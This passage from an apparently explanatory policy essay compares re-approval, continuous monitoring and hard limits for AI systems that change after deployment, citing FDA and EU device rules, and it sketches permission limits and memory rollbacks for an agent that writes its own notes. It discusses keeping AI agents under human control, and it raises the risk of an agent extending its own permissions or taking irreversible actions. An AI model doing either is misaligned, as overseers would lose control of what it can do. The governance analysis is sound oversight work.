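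- refunds above £50 need a person's approval, whatever the notes contain;
- the agent can't add tools or extend its own permissions;
- each month, the provider runs 500 stored cases with the current notes and restores an earlier copy of the memory if the error rate exceeds a set level.

The provider only has to show that the limits hold for any notes the agent might write, which is easier to test than a prediction of what those notes will say. The FDA's suggested boundaries for automatic updates are the closest existing rule.

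Limits of this kind work best when harm depends on what an agent can access, and less well when harm comes from what the agent says. An agent permitted only to answer questions can still give dangerous medical advice. So planned-change rules can probably cover an agent that does one job with fixed permissions. For an agent that will do whatever its user asks, the user's choices matter more than the provider's plan, and the rules would need to apply to whoever connects the tools and sets the task.

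### Re-approval, monitoring or limits on change

Both the FDA and the EU require re-approval by default after a significant unplanned change to a system. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA recently kept to this position when it refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from its review. The main argument for re-approval is that a provider has an interest in passing its own tests and may overlook what they leave out, while an outside reviewer can ask for different tests. OpenAI overlooked such a gap with the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

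Critics of reassessment object that its cost discourages improvement. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how the burden of reassessment in the EU often leads makers to sell devices with a static model, which can't adjust to drift. A proposed reform of the EU's device law would add change plans similar to the FDA's. These plans should help with routine retraining, but they can cover only the changes makers can foresee when they apply.

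Advocates of continuous monitoring want to judge a system by its current results. *AEGIS* argues for this because current rules provide no systematic response when performance drifts. *From Bench to Bedside* calls for oversight throughout the life of healthcare AI, and the review of radiology devices says regulators should require standard public reporting of monitoring and retraining triggers as a condition of authorising a plan. Of these approaches, only monitoring can detect a change in the world around a fixed system. But it finds problems after they have harmed some patients, and the hospital in the example took nine weeks to detect a 5-point fall.

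Fewer people openly argue for limiting adaptation, although most medical device makers do so by locking their models. The FDA takes a milder approach, preferring a few specific changes within a fixed intended use. A limit takes effect on the first day, without needing 253 cases first. But it gives up some of the benefit of learning, and a locked model still needs monitoring for drift.

The choice between monitoring, a new assessment, and strict limits should depend mainly on how quickly people can see the harm and whether they can undo it. A program that forecasts hospital beds can retrain often under monitoring alone, since its errors show up quickly and do little harm. A change of purpose, such as from scheduling meetings to ranking applicants, justifies a new assessment because the old tests never covered the new use. Strict limits should come first for an agent that can move money or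 delete records, because a single irreversible action can do harm long before there are enough cases to estimate the risk.
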